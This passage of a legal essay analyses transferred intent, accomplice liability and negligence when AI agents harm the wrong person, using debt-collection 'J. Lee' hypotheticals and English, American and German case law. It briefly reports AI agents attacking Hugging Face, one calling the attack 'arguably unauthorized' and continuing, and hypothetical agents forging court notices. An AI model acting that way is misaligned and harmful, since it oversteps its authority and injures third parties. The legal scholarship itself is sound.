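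The Restatements accept both versions within limits. Under the Restatement (Second) passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Intentional Torts*, a defendant is liable for battery if they intended to cause either contact with "the other or a third person" or fear of such contact. Kutner reports that American courts have generally followed these rules.

William Prosser, an influential American writer on torts, went much further in a 1967 article. He claimed that intent to commit any one of five torts would support liability for any of the others. The five were battery, assault, false imprisonment, trespass to land and trespass to chattels (interference with movable property), all of which descended from the old English action of trespass. Under Prosser's rule, someone who throws a rock at a neighbour's tree and accidentally hits a person nobody knew was there has committed an intentional battery.

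Kutner argues that this was never the law. The old action of trespass didn't require an intent to cause harm, so judges had no need to transfer one. Prosser relied on *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), in which a man threw a lit firework into a market-house, two other people threw it on, and it exploded in the plaintiff's face. The first thrower was liable because his act had set the force in motion, whatever he had meant to happen. Kutner finds that the other cases Prosser cited do not support the rule either. He also objects that Prosser's version would hold people liable for intentional wrongs that look nothing like what they intended, and this objection is at least as persuasive as the history.

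The newest statement of the American rules is narrower than Prosser's list. The American Law Institute (ALI) publishes the Restatements, and its *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026) describes a volume whose first chapter covers transferred intent. According to the ALI Adviser's *Torts*, the project covers only wrongs against natural persons, namely battery, assault, false imprisonment and a newly named tort, the purposeful infliction of bodily harm. This excludes both of Prosser's property torts, and it would exclude most of what AI agents have done to companies such as Hugging Face, because companies are not natural persons.

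### From damaged data to injured people

The quarrel over Prosser's rule matters for AI agents because an agent may cause a different kind of harm from the one its user intended. Suppose a user orders an agent to erase a business rival's records, but the agent erases a clinic's records by mistake, including a note of a patient's allergy. The patient then takes the wrong drug and nearly dies.

In criminal law, the intent does not carry over to the patient's injury, because an intent to damage things cannot become an intent to injure people. This is the reverse of *Pembliton*, and the *Model Penal Code* also requires harm of the same kind. In tort, the patient would need Prosser's wide version and a ruling that erasing data interferes with movable property. Even then the claim looks weak, because the old action of trespass covered only direct physical interference, and the patient was injured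 indirectly, when a doctor relied on a record that was missing a note.

The user may still be liable for the injury on other grounds. If the user knew that the agent might hit medical systems and went ahead anyway, the user was reckless toward patients, and liability for that doesn't depend on transferred intent. If the patient died, the user might face a homicide charge under rules that apply regardless of whom the offender had in mind. Stark notes that under English law a person can be convicted of manslaughter when a death results from their unlawful and dangerous act, even if the act was aimed at nobody. Some American states have a felony-murder rule, which in its broadest form covers any killing during a serious crime. These rules are controversial because they punish people for much more than they intended.

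### The doctrine and the four J. Lees

In variant 4, the user told the agent to ruin J. Lee and it ruined a namesake, so there is a harmful intent to transfer. If the user had hunted down the wrong J. Lee in person, it would be a case of mistaken identity. Husak reports that every jurisdiction convicts in such cases without difficulty, since the attacker hit the person he aimed at. From the user's side, the agent's error looks more like a missed shot, which *Latimer* covers.

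The harm to the namesake must still fit an offence or a tort. "Ruining" someone is not a crime in itself, so a prosecutor would have to look at what the agent did, such as sending threats or forging documents, and at whether the user intended that kind of harm. The civil doctrine may be of limited help because it developed around physical attacks and confinement, and a campaign of messages that gets someone fired is neither a battery nor a false imprisonment. The namesake would probably have to sue for something like defamation and prove the claim without relying on transferred intent.

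In variant 1, the firm wanted J. Lee to pay a debt of $4,000. Transferring that intent to the namesake gives only a lawful intent to collect a debt, from someone who turns out not to owe it. Transfer fails in variant 2 for the same reason. The duck hunter is a close comparison because he was also doing something permitted when the harm occurred. Most lawyers reach a similar result when someone shoots at an attacker in self-defence and hits a bystander. The shooter's justification usually protects him against a murder charge over the bystander as well.

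Variant 3 is different because the harm fell on the intended person, so there is no second victim to whom intent could transfer. The problem was the forged court notice, and if anything in the case resembles an intent to deceive J. Lee, it belongs to the agent. Transferred intent has only ever moved a wrongdoer's intent from one victim to another, not from one actor to another. The attack on Hugging Face poses the same difficulty, because OpenAI had no harmful intent for a court to transfer.

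Two arguments might extend the doctrine to a few careless deployers. The first is that recklessness can transfer too. Williams saw no reason why it shouldn't, and Stark discusses an archer who knowingly endangers one bystander and hits another whom he had not noticed. Similarly, a manager might know that the agent sometimes sends forged notices to debtors but do nothing, and the agent might then send one to a stranger. The manager's recklessness toward the debtors could count as recklessness toward the stranger. Stark would prefer a separate crime of reckless endangerment to this kind of transfer.

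The other argument is that the firm itself had intent, since tort law can treat substantial certainty of harm as intent. A firm that runs an agent on 50,000 accounts, and knows the agent picks the wrong person once in every thousand, can be nearly sure of harming about 50 strangers. But a comment in the Restatement (Third) would limit this test to harm to a particular victim, or to a small group of people in one area. Without that limit, every large manufacturer and railway would count as intending the accidents it can statistically predict.

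The first view can therefore reach malicious users but not most deployers, and it would not decide any of the incidents recorded in 2026. Even if Shambaugh's anonymous operator ordered the post, the agent attacked the person such an order would have named. Variant 4 also differs from the old cases of Latimer's belt and Blackstone's poison because the agent itself chose the victim. It searched the records and settled on the wrong J. Lee, as a hired human might have done.

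## When someone else picks the victim: instigators, accomplices and AI agents

The English case that established transferred malice already involved delegation. In the 1570s John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so he could marry another woman, and he asked Alexander Archer for help. Crofts's *The Poisoned Apple of Malice* reprints the law reporter Edmund Plowden's account. Archer advised poison, bought arsenic and gave it to Saunders, who put it in a roasted apple and gave the apple to his wife, who was ill. She ate a little and passed the rest to their daughter Eleanor, who was about three. Saunders objected that apples were bad for small children, but he let Eleanor eat it because taking it away might have aroused suspicion. His wife recovered, but Eleanor died.

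The judges held that Saunders had murdered his daughter, since he had acted with malice toward his wife. His wife was not guilty, because she had given the child the apple without knowing it was poisoned. Archer's case was harder, because he had supplied the poison but had never meant the child any harm. The judges held that he was not an accessory to her murder, though they may have had doubts. *Examining Intent through the Lens of Complicity* (Eldar, 2015) reports that the court delayed publishing the acquittal so that Archer could seek a pardon, which would keep the ruling from becoming a precedent.

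### Why Archer went free

Scholars still disagree about why Archer was not liable for the child's death. David Ormerod stresses in his textbook that Saunders was present when his wife gave their daughter the apple. Michael Bohlander gives his presence no weight, and Eldar concedes that it may have made no difference to physical causation. Eldar disagrees with both, arguing that the question is whether Saunders changed the victim deliberately. On this view, Archer would still be innocent of the child's death if Saunders had arranged for his wife to pass on the apple and then left the house. If Saunders had tried to snatch the apple away and failed, the death would have been an accident in the course of the agreed crime, and both men would be liable. Because Saunders instead watched in silence, he killed his daughter through his unsuspecting wife, and Archer had no part in that second crime.

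The eighteenth-century judge Michael Foster made a similar distinction. He thought an instigator should answer for the probable consequences of his advice, but not for a crime that the perpetrator, "following the suggestions of his own wicked heart", knowingly commits against a different victim.

Eldar also uses cases like this to argue that intent concerns a particular victim. Suppose someone supplies poison for a man to kill his wife, and the man uses it on a different person. The supplier wanted a human being dead and one died, so the type reading of intent suggests that the supplier is a party to the murder. Few people would accept that. The method matters much less, since nobody would excuse the supplier if the man had killed his wife with the same poison but in a different dish than planned.

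This is a good objection to the type reading when the perpetrator makes a fresh choice. It is weaker when the perpetrator makes a mistake, as the agent did in variant 4, because nobody decided to commit a different crime.

### Four tests for the person who gave the order

In 1980, David Lanham identified four approaches to cases in which a perpetrator harms someone other than the instigator's intended victim. The approaches, which Eldar sets out, lead to different results in variant 4, where a user orders an agent to ruin J. Lee and it ruins another person with the same name.

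- *Causation*: The instigator is liable if the harm resulted directly from the attempt to carry out the order. The user is liable, however strange the mix-up, because the agent ruined the namesake while trying to ruin J. Lee.
- *Negligence*: The instigator is liable if a reasonable person would have foreseen the change of victim. A user who supplied only a common name is liable. One who supplied an address, a photograph and a date of birth may not be.
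- *Recklessness*: The instigator must have been aware of the risk and gone ahead. The user is liable if the agent reported two people called J. Lee and the user told it to pick one.
- *Agreement*: The instigator must have agreed to the harm to the person who suffered it. An order to ruin one J. Lee does not cover a namesake, but an order to ruin every J. Lee in the city would.

Lanham preferred a causation test and thought the court was wrong to let Archer off, since the child died as a direct result of the attempt on her mother. Eldar replies that Saunders's silence made the child's death a separate offence.

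The recklessness and agreement tests do not really transfer intent, since both depend on the instigator's attitude to the actual victim. Of the two remaining tests, causation and negligence, Eldar reports that most writers prefer negligence. That test makes it harder to convict an instigator than someone who acts alone. Latimer was guilty even though the jury found that he had no reason to expect his belt to hit the woman. The difference seems reasonable because Latimer controlled the swing, whereas an instigator relies on someone else's judgment and can be surprised in many more ways.

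### Rose, Rosahl and the wrong house

In German law, mistaking the victim's identity does not reduce an attacker's liability, but missing the intended target can. According to *Pech auf der ganzen Linie* (Mitsch 2006), a model exam answer, most German lawyers think that an attacker who misses his target and hits someone else does not harm that person intentionally. In Germany, Latimer would probably have been guilty of attempting to injure the man and, at most, of negligently injuring the woman.

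Delegation makes it hard to tell whether an error is one of identity or of aim. The standard example is a nineteenth-century Prussian case, summarised in teaching notes from the Universität Bonn. Rosahl promised Rose a large reward for shooting a carpenter named Schliebe. Rose knew Schliebe well and lay in wait for him, but at dusk he shot a man named Harnisch, whom he took for Schliebe. Rose had mistaken his victim's identity, but Rosahl had not confused anyone, so from his side the killing resembled a shot that missed its target.

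German courts hold that the mistake does not help the instigator either. Mitsch reports that academic writers tend to disagree, comparing a hired attacker who errs to a bullet or a thrown object that goes off course. In Mitsch's example, a man hires someone to beat up H in a stable, and the attacker beats up N by mistake. On the courts' view, the man instigated a completed assault with a dangerous weapon. On the rival view, he is probably guilty only of negligently injuring N, because attempting to instigate this offence is not a crime in Germany. Some scholars would convict him of instigating an attempted assault on H. Mitsch thinks this satisfies people's sense of justice but has almost no basis in doctrine.

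The difference could be large in cases involving AI agents, which mostly concern offences less serious than murder. If German courts treated an agent's mistake like a stray bullet, a malicious user might face little or no criminal liability for a campaign of threats against the wrong J. Lee.

The courts' view has its own weakness, according to a worksheet from the Universität Tübingen (2025). If the perpetrator notices the mistake and tries again with the right victim, the instigator would have to answer for both crimes, though he wanted only one. An agent could make this much worse by working through a list of twenty people called J. Lee until it found the right one.

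An arson case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2024) involved repeated mistakes of this kind. A man suspected someone of informing on him to the police and, as punishment, asked an acquaintance to burn the garage of that person's family. He pointed out the farmstead briefly from a moving car at night and later sent the wrong address. The acquaintance and two others followed Google Maps to a house 500 metres away and set fire to a stranger's garage. The owner put the fire out. When the man saw that the farmstead was untouched, he demanded another attempt, and the group went back to the same wrong house. After the mistake came to light, the man showed his acquaintance the right property, and the fire there did €1.6 million of damage.

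The court upheld the man's conviction for three separate instigations, two of them involving the wrong house. It held that an instigator is liable for a mistake of identity that is foreseeable from ordinary experience. The man had knowingly given up control of events, and the brief drive in the dark and the wrong address had created the risk of confusion. This reasoning is close to Lanham's negligence test. The court also had reason to count three crimes because the arsonists thought each time that they had finished, and acted again only when he urged them to. An agent that retried on its own would need no such urging, so the ruling does not answer the Tübingen objection for the list of twenty.

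The foreseeability limit protects instigators but not full partners in a crime. Heuser (2019), in *Error in persona bei Mittäterschaft*, discusses a group that planned to rob two drug dealers and instead broke the nose of a friend who arrived first. The man behind the plan was guilty along with the friend's attacker. No one in the group knew the dealers, so identifying them was part of the plan, and the court held that the plan carried the risk of a mix-up. The same reasoning could apply to a user who leaves an agent to work out which J. Lee is the right one.

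### Victims the attacker never sees

The following year the BGH (2025) considered an attacker who had no human helper and did not see his victim. He built a firebomb that looked like a carton of wine and would go off when someone lifted it. One night in March 2024 he left it beside the car of his wife's former lover. A neighbour walking his dog picked it up and suffered burns to about a quarter of his body.

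The court treated this as a mistake of identity rather than a blow gone astray. The bomb had worked as the attacker planned, exploding when somebody lifted the carton. He had picked out his victim indirectly, by where he put the bomb, and it did not matter that the neighbour did not intend to drive the car. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the attacker had accepted the risk to passers-by.

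An AI agent's user also identifies the victim indirectly, by description. If the agent harms a namesake who fits the description, the court's reasoning suggests that events went as the user planned and that the user intended the harm in the legal sense. That reasoning would not extend as easily to an agent that had the correct address and ignored it, because the agent would have departed from the plan.

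Safferling (2026), in *Die Abgrenzung zwischen Error in persona und aberratio ictus bei mittelbarer Individualisierung*, reports criticism that the decision stretches intent too far. Under a rival test, the result depends on whether the victim was within the range of the risk the attacker created. Safferling doubts that this covers a passer-by who acted on his own initiative when the attacker had one particular man in mind. That seems lenient toward someone who leaves a bomb on a public pavement. But the test would be useful for AI agents. A namesake is well within the range of the risk created by an order to ruin "J. Lee", while a clinic whose server crashes under the agent's messages probably is not.

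### Gnango, Jogee and the limits of complicity

English law lets intent transfer for accomplices too, and the UK Supreme Court applied this broadly in *R v Gnango* (2011). In 2007 Armel Gnango, then 17, exchanged shots in a London car park with a man in a red bandana. A bullet from the other man's gun killed Magda Pniewska, a care worker on her way home. Police arrested a suspect, but prosecutors never charged him. They charged Gnango with murder, although he had not fired the fatal shot and was the person the gunman was trying to kill.

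The court restored his conviction, with one judge dissenting. According to the leading judgment, Gnango had agreed to a gunfight and so had encouraged the other man to shoot at him. On this view, he was an accomplice to an attempt on his own life, and when the bullet hit Pniewska, the intent to kill transferred to her for both men. Lords Brown and Clarke preferred to call him a principal in an agreed exchange of fire. Richard Buxton, whose criticism Eldar reports, objects that Gnango at most wanted to help the man *try* to kill him, not succeed.

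The Gnango judgment depended on an agreement to shoot and be shot at, though the judges also noted the foreseeable risk to bystanders. If two business rivals' AI agents attacked each other and brought down a third company's server, a prosecutor relying on Gnango would need to show that the rivals had agreed to the fight, or that one had intentionally encouraged the other's attack.

Five years later, the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016) narrowed another route to accomplice liability. For about 30 years, someone who joined in one crime could be guilty of a further crime their partner committed, merely because they foresaw that it might happen. Ameen Jogee had shouted encouragement outside a house while his friend stabbed a man to death inside. The jury convicted him of murder after the judge told them it was enough that he realised his friend might use the knife with intent to cause serious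 harm. The Supreme Court held that the rule was a mistake, and that foresight is only evidence that an accomplice intended to help with the further crime.

*Jogee* left three rules in place that would matter for agents:

- An accomplice need not know which crime the perpetrator will choose, provided that it falls within the range the accomplice meant to assist. A member of a terrorist group who guided a car to a country inn was guilty although he did not know whether the attack would be a shooting or a bombing. "Ruin J. Lee" is an order of this open-ended kind.
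- Intent can be conditional. A manager who saw an agent forge court notices in trial runs, and launched it unchanged, would give a jury evidence that the manager intended forgery if polite letters failed.
- Someone who joins in an unlawful act that any reasonable person would see as risking some harm can be guilty of manslaughter if a death results. The exception is an overwhelming act by the perpetrator that nobody in the accomplice's place could have contemplated.

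### A bullet, a helper or an accomplice

All of these rules assume a human perpetrator. Before a court could apply any of them to an AI agent, it would have to decide what the agent most resembles. The table shows the probable consequences of each answer for the person who gave the instruction.

| The agent resembles | It ruins a namesake by mistake (variant 4) | It notices the mistake and carries on | It forges a court notice (variant 3) |
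|---|---|---|---|
| A bullet | England: the full offence. Germany: an attempt at most, plus any negligence | No change, because a bullet makes no choices | No intent to forge, so recklessness or negligence at most |
| An unwitting helper | Much the same as for a bullet | Probably still liable | Liable for forgery only if the firm meant the agent to forge |
| An accomplice | Liable, perhaps only if the mix-up was foreseeable | Not liable for the namesake's ruin, like Archer | Liable for forgery only if the firm meant to encourage it |

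The bullet analogy is closest to the law's present view that software is an instrument of whoever uses it. But it leaves out the step at which variant 4 went wrong, where the agent searches records and selects a person. A user can make that selection safer by adding a date of birth, whereas a gunman cannot give a bullet any such information.

An unwitting helper is a better match. English lawyers call someone like Saunders's wife an innocent agent and treat the person who uses her as the perpetrator. The court can then examine the perpetrator's state of mind without having to find anyone else guilty. In Eldar's example, a father sends his young son to poison the boy's mother, but the boy poisons his sister instead. The father has missed his target, whether the boy confused the two or bungled the delivery.

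One of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued, so it may seem odd to call it unwitting. An adult who reasoned like this would no longer be an innocent agent. Hefendehl, in *Vorlesung Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil*, sets out the German argument that a person cannot commit a crime through someone who is fully responsible for it, though German lawyers disagree about whether there are exceptions. But a helper can also be innocent because the law does not hold them responsible, as with a small child who half understands the errand. AI agents are closer to the child, since no court can convict them. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that the chain of causes leading back to an instigator ends when a *responsible* person makes a free choice. By that reasoning, an AI agent's decision to continue would not break the chain, and its user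 would remain liable.

An instigator's guilt derives from the perpetrator's. In Germany the perpetrator must have acted intentionally and unlawfully, and in England an accessory is guilty of the same offence as the principal. Users of AI agents resemble instigators because they give orders in words and the agents make plans to carry them out. But if an agent cannot commit an offence, its user cannot be an accessory to one, and on this analysis a user who ordered J. Lee's ruin would escape liability.

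If the law recognised AI agents as perpetrators, users would benefit whenever an agent knowingly chose a different victim, because they would be in Archer's position. The better an agent became at detecting its mistakes, the more often its user could blame it for ignoring them. This is a strong reason to treat agents as innocent helpers when users give malicious orders, perhaps with the German limit that the mix-up must have been foreseeable.

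### The people who wrote the program

An agent has a programmer as well as a user. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* examines the criminal responsibility of people who program self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Bo argues that only people commit crimes with these systems, because the systems cannot supply the mental and physical elements of an offence. Programmers would therefore be direct perpetrators, not accomplices of a machine. According to Bo, Gabriel Hallevy disagrees about what AI systems can supply. Bo does not examine whether a programmer could be an accomplice of the *user*, which would be the natural charge against someone who knowingly built a harassment agent for a malicious customer.

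Programmers are usually a long way from the harm, so Bo concentrates on causation. Her test requires that the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and that preventing it was part of the programmer's job. Bo thinks a programmer who designed an algorithm badly could meet this test, but arguably could not foresee errors caused by someone else's mislabelled training data. In the J. Lee example, a programmer who let the agent match people by surname and initial alone is more likely to meet the test than one who wrote a good matching rule that failed because the customer file was corrupted.

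Prosecutors have tended to look first at the person nearest the machine. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver, who had allegedly been streaming television, and dropped the criminal investigation of Uber.

In most of the cases Bo expects, the programmers did not intend a crime, so the charge would have to be based on recklessness or negligence. Either can be enough for a charge over a fatal car accident, but negligence is not enough for a war crime charge when an autonomous weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers. Lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough for that charge at the International Criminal Court.

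## The second view: a deployer answers for the risks that made the deployment careless

Most firms that deploy AI agents don't want anyone hurt, so the people their agents harm will usually have to argue that the firm was careless. An American negligence claim has five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, legal cause and injury. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts consider foreseeability when assessing three of them.

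- *Duty*: Did the firm have to take care to protect people like the claimant? A judge decides this, and in most states foreseeability is among the most important factors.
- *Breach*: Did the firm take less care than a reasonable firm would have, given how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was? A jury usually decides.
- *Legal cause*: Was the claimant's injury of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk? This is usually a jury question too.

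Breach depends on the danger someone creates, regardless of the harm that results. Abungu repeats an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they expose other people to the same dangers. Similarly, two firms that let their agents match customers by name alone are equally careless, even if one firm's agent only annoys a few strangers and the other's causes someone to lose a job. At the legal cause stage, the jury looks at what happened to the particular claimant.

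### A railway platform, a harbour and a manhole

The best-known American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, though nothing about it showed this. They exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell over and injured Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the guards owed a duty only to people they could foreseeably endanger, and that Palsgraf was not one of them. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that whether her injury was too remote was a question of legal cause for the jury.

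In variant 1, the agent told the namesake's employer about a debt that belonged to another J. Lee. The namesake would pass Cardozo's test because an agent that searches by name endangers people who share the name. The test would probably exclude one of the employer's customers whose order arrived late because the namesake no longer worked there.

In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that a careless party is liable only for a foreseeable kind of damage. A ship's crew had carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire, and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, although anyone could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf. The defendants were therefore not liable for the fire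 damage.

Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords decided for an eight-year-old boy who had been badly burned. Post Office workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. The boy was playing there when a lamp fell into the hole and exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, and the court held that this was enough.

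The outcomes depended heavily on how the courts described the harm. The Privy Council would have found the harm foreseeable if it had asked whether spilled oil might damage the wharf, and the House of Lords would have reached the opposite result by asking whether a lamp might explode. The English Court of Appeal described the harm more narrowly in *Doughty v Turner* (1964), after a cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals. The factory could have foreseen that a splash might burn someone, but the worker was burned by an eruption a minute or two later, caused by a chemical reaction nobody knew about. The court treated this as a different kind of accident.

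Even the fire in Sydney Harbour was later held to be foreseeable. The owners of two damaged ships brought their own case, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), and the trial judge found that a fire had been possible but very unlikely. The Privy Council held that a reasonable engineer would not have ignored even a small risk that was so easy to avoid. The wharf's owners had a reason not to argue in the first case that the fire was foreseeable. If it was, they had been careless to let the welding continue, and at the time that could have defeated their whole claim.

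### Choosing a description of the risk

The namesake's claim could succeed or fail solely on whether the harm is described in general terms or in detail, so the firm in variant 1 would have good reason to describe it in detail. Abungu expects that in cases about AI agents generally, claimants will describe the risk in general terms and defendants will stress the particular chain of events.

| Description of the harm in variant 1 | Foreseeable? | Precaution it suggests |
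|---|---|---|
| This agent told this employer about this debt | No | None that anyone could have planned |
| An agent that searches by name told a namesake's employer about a debt | Yes | A second identity check, or a ban on contacting employers |
| An agent contacted the wrong person | Yes | A second identity check |
| An agent caused harm | Yes, but this is true of almost any agent | Not using an agent at all |

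Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, a rule lawyers call the scope of risk. In the Restatement's own illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her toe and breaks it. Handing her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone. Her broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it.

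This ties the description to the reason for taking care. A reasonable firm would check identities because agents confuse people who share a name, and that is what happened to the namesake in variant 1. The employer's name doesn't strengthen the case for checking, so a court should leave it out of the description. "An agent caused harm" is too broad because it doesn't identify anything the firm should have done differently, other than not use the agent.

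In variant 2, the agent identified the right J. Lee but its message reached a stranger. A second identity check would not have prevented this, so the stranger would have to show that the firm was careless in some other way, such as by not confirming email addresses. The forged court notice in variant 3 is harder still, because a firm can be very careful about identities and never think about forgery. Whether it should have thought about forgery depends on what people knew about such agents at the time and on how this one had behaved in trials.

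Section 29 leaves some uncertainty, so different judges could decide the same accident differently. In *Doughty*, the court would still have had to decide whether a splash and an eruption are the same risk. Abungu cites a warning by Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues that it is unclear how courts will decide whether an injury from AI was unforeseeable.

### What a second identity check is worth

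A firm that foresees a risk does not have to prevent it if the burden of doing so is too great. American courts often weigh the risk against that burden with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Under the formula, omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution's burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

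Suppose the debt-collection firm runs its agent on 20,000 accounts, and the agent picks the wrong person 0.2% of the time. Each mistake costs its victim $1,500 on average. A second identity check would cost $10,000 and prevent 90% of the mistakes.

- People misidentified without the check: 20,000 × 0.002 = 40
- Expected loss without the check: 40 × $1,500 = $60,000
- Loss the check would prevent: 0.9 × $60,000 = $54,000
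- Cost of the check: $10,000

The firm should compare the $10,000 with $54,000 rather than $60,000, because the check would miss some mistakes. The case is still clear, since the check costs 50 cents per account and prevents $2.70 of expected loss. The check would be worth its cost unless the agent's error rate fell below about 0.04%, or seven or eight people in 20,000.

A firm that pays for the check will still harm about four people, at an expected cost of $6,000. Another check at the same price would not be worth buying, so the firm has been careful enough and owes those four nothing in negligence.

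Factual cause produces an odder result. If the firm skips the check, it harms 40 people, 36 of whom the check would have saved. Nobody may be able to tell which 36. A civil claimant normally has to prove only that the check would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and for each of the 40 the chance is 90%. All 40 could therefore win, including the four whom the check would not have saved.

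If the check caught only 40% of the mistakes, it would still prevent $24,000 of loss for $10,000, so skipping it would still be careless. But it would have had only a 40% chance of preventing any given victim's loss. Without better evidence, every victim could lose in court, so the firm could escape liability entirely despite its carelessness.

Abungu notes that courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct made the facts hard to establish. In one case Abungu cites, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody saw how it happened. A firm that kept no record of how its agent chose people would be in a similar position. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that developers should keep accurate logs to show that they took care, and deployers have much the same reason to do so.

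The formula also assumes that the firm knows its error rate. A firm that never measured it cannot use its ignorance as a defense, because negligence covers what a reasonable firm would have known. Measuring it would take fairly little work. Checking 1,000 of the accounts by hand would give about an 86% chance of finding at least one wrong J. Lee.

A deployer can be careless even if its agent makes fewer mistakes than people do. If human clerks had picked the wrong person 0.5% of the time, switching to the agent would have spared 60 people, but skipping the check would still be careless. Herbosch makes a similar point about a doctor who uses a diagnostic system that outperforms human doctors but is worse than other readily available systems. Herbosch would judge a deployer on whether it chose a suitable agent, how closely it supervised the agent, and whether it kept relying on the agent after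 seeing the results. More supervision is generally more careful, but people who must watch a system constantly or dismiss frequent warnings become less attentive.

Hand's formula counts a dollar saved by the firm the same as a dollar lost by a stranger, which is a serious objection to it. Abungu reports Gregory Keating's view that the law should require people to avoid as much physical injury as they reasonably can, even when the precautions cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the loss may fall. Each of the 40 people could lose $1,500, or 39 could lose almost nothing while one loses a job worth $60,000.

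### Other people's choices and malicious users

In variant 1, the agent only sent a message, and the employer decided to dismiss the namesake. Under section 34 of the Restatement, when someone else's independent act also contributes to a harm, the test is still whether the harm came from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. The risk that an employer will react this way is one of the main reasons not to tell employers about people's debts, so the employer's decision should not protect the firm from liability.

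The same rule makes the agent's legal status less important in negligence than in criminal law, where treating the agent as an accomplice could free the person who gave the order from liability. In negligence, a court would apply the same test whether it regarded the agent's choice as part of the firm's own conduct or as a separate act.

Under section 33, someone who intentionally causes harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely. Intentional and reckless wrongdoers are both liable for a wider range of harms than careless ones. How wide that range is depends on their culpability, the harm they intended or threatened, and how far they fell short of proper care. They are not liable for harm if their conduct did not increase the risk of it.

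This could help some victims whom transferred intent does not cover. Suppose a user orders a flood of abusive messages aimed at J. Lee, and the flood crashes a mail server, causing a patient's urgent referral to go missing. If the user has committed an intentional wrong against Lee, section 33 lets the patient argue that the injury is within the wider range. A firm that caused the same injury by mistakenly sending too many polite reminders would be more likely to avoid liability.

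### Whether agents are too unpredictable for negligence

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee worried that AI could defeat foreseeability altogether. In Abungu's summary of the argument, AI models find patterns that no human can visualise and reach solutions no human would have thought of. If a system's builders cannot predict what it will do, it seems unfair to expect a reasonable person to.

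Herbosch thinks existing law can handle harm caused by AI agents. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and people can foresee that an agent will make mistakes and what those mistakes may lead to. Someone who relies on an agent is taking a risk, and courts have long decided which risks are unreasonable. Doctors, for example, can be negligent even though the law doesn't require them to save every patient. Herbosch suspects that Bathaee and others with similar worries attribute the traits of a future general intelligence to current AI.

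This answer seems right for the J. Lee example, since confusing two people with the same name is a familiar mistake. But Herbosch also relies on current systems being limited to specific tasks, which makes their possible harms easy to list. That was already doubtful for the general-purpose agents of 2025, and it is more doubtful now. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face had started from a narrow task. Herbosch concedes that more autonomous agents might cause kinds of harm that nobody can foresee. Bathaee's worry is therefore most persuasive for the first harm of a new kind. Once people have read about an incident, the next firm will find it much harder to say that nobody could have expected a similar one.

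Abungu goes further than Herbosch and argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they chose. Developers could build simpler systems whose workings people can follow, such as decision trees or sets of fixed rules, but they usually choose complex neural networks because these perform better. They also choose to train agents by rewarding success and letting them find their own methods. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices" and concludes that courts should make it easier for injured people to prove foreseeability against developers.

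Abungu answers three objections. The first is that opacity is a feature of complex systems, but Abungu replies that developers could still reduce it by making different choices. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on understanding their models, but Abungu responds that they mostly treat this work as secondary to performance. The third is that the whole industry builds its systems this way, but courts have often held that an industry's customs can fall below a reasonable standard of care.

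The first reply is the least convincing. No decision tree can read a customer's email and negotiate a payment plan, so a developer who insisted on a predictable system would have to build a different product. Abungu comes close to conceding this when explaining that claimants should not have to trace their injury to a particular design choice because opacity is part of how the technology works. That makes the argument look more like a case for strict liability than for finding fault.

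The argument is stronger against some deployers, although Abungu does not apply it to them. A debt-collection firm often has a real alternative, because ordinary software can send a standard letter to a confirmed address. If the firm uses an agent for this job that can also look up employers and write its own messages, it has chosen an unpredictable method for a task that did not need one.

### Whether broad categories make everything foreseeable

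Abungu's main proposal concerns duty. Courts in some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Courts in others, such as New York, look closely at the facts of each case, which lets judges dismiss claims before a jury hears them. Abungu would have these courts recognise a broad category of foreseeable harm, covering any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent.

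In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. Under the detailed approach, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this scheduling error, and might win without a trial. Under the broad category, the patient's family would only have to show a personal injury from a malfunction or misalignment, though they would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was close enough to the foreseeable risk.

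One objection is that almost any injury from an agent fits one of those three words, so the duty stage no longer filters out any claims. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have objected more generally to removing foreseeability from duty, arguing that it burdens people unreasonably and that nobody can take precautions against a harm they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability remains part of breach and legal cause, and that a broader duty might still encourage general precautions such as more transparent models.

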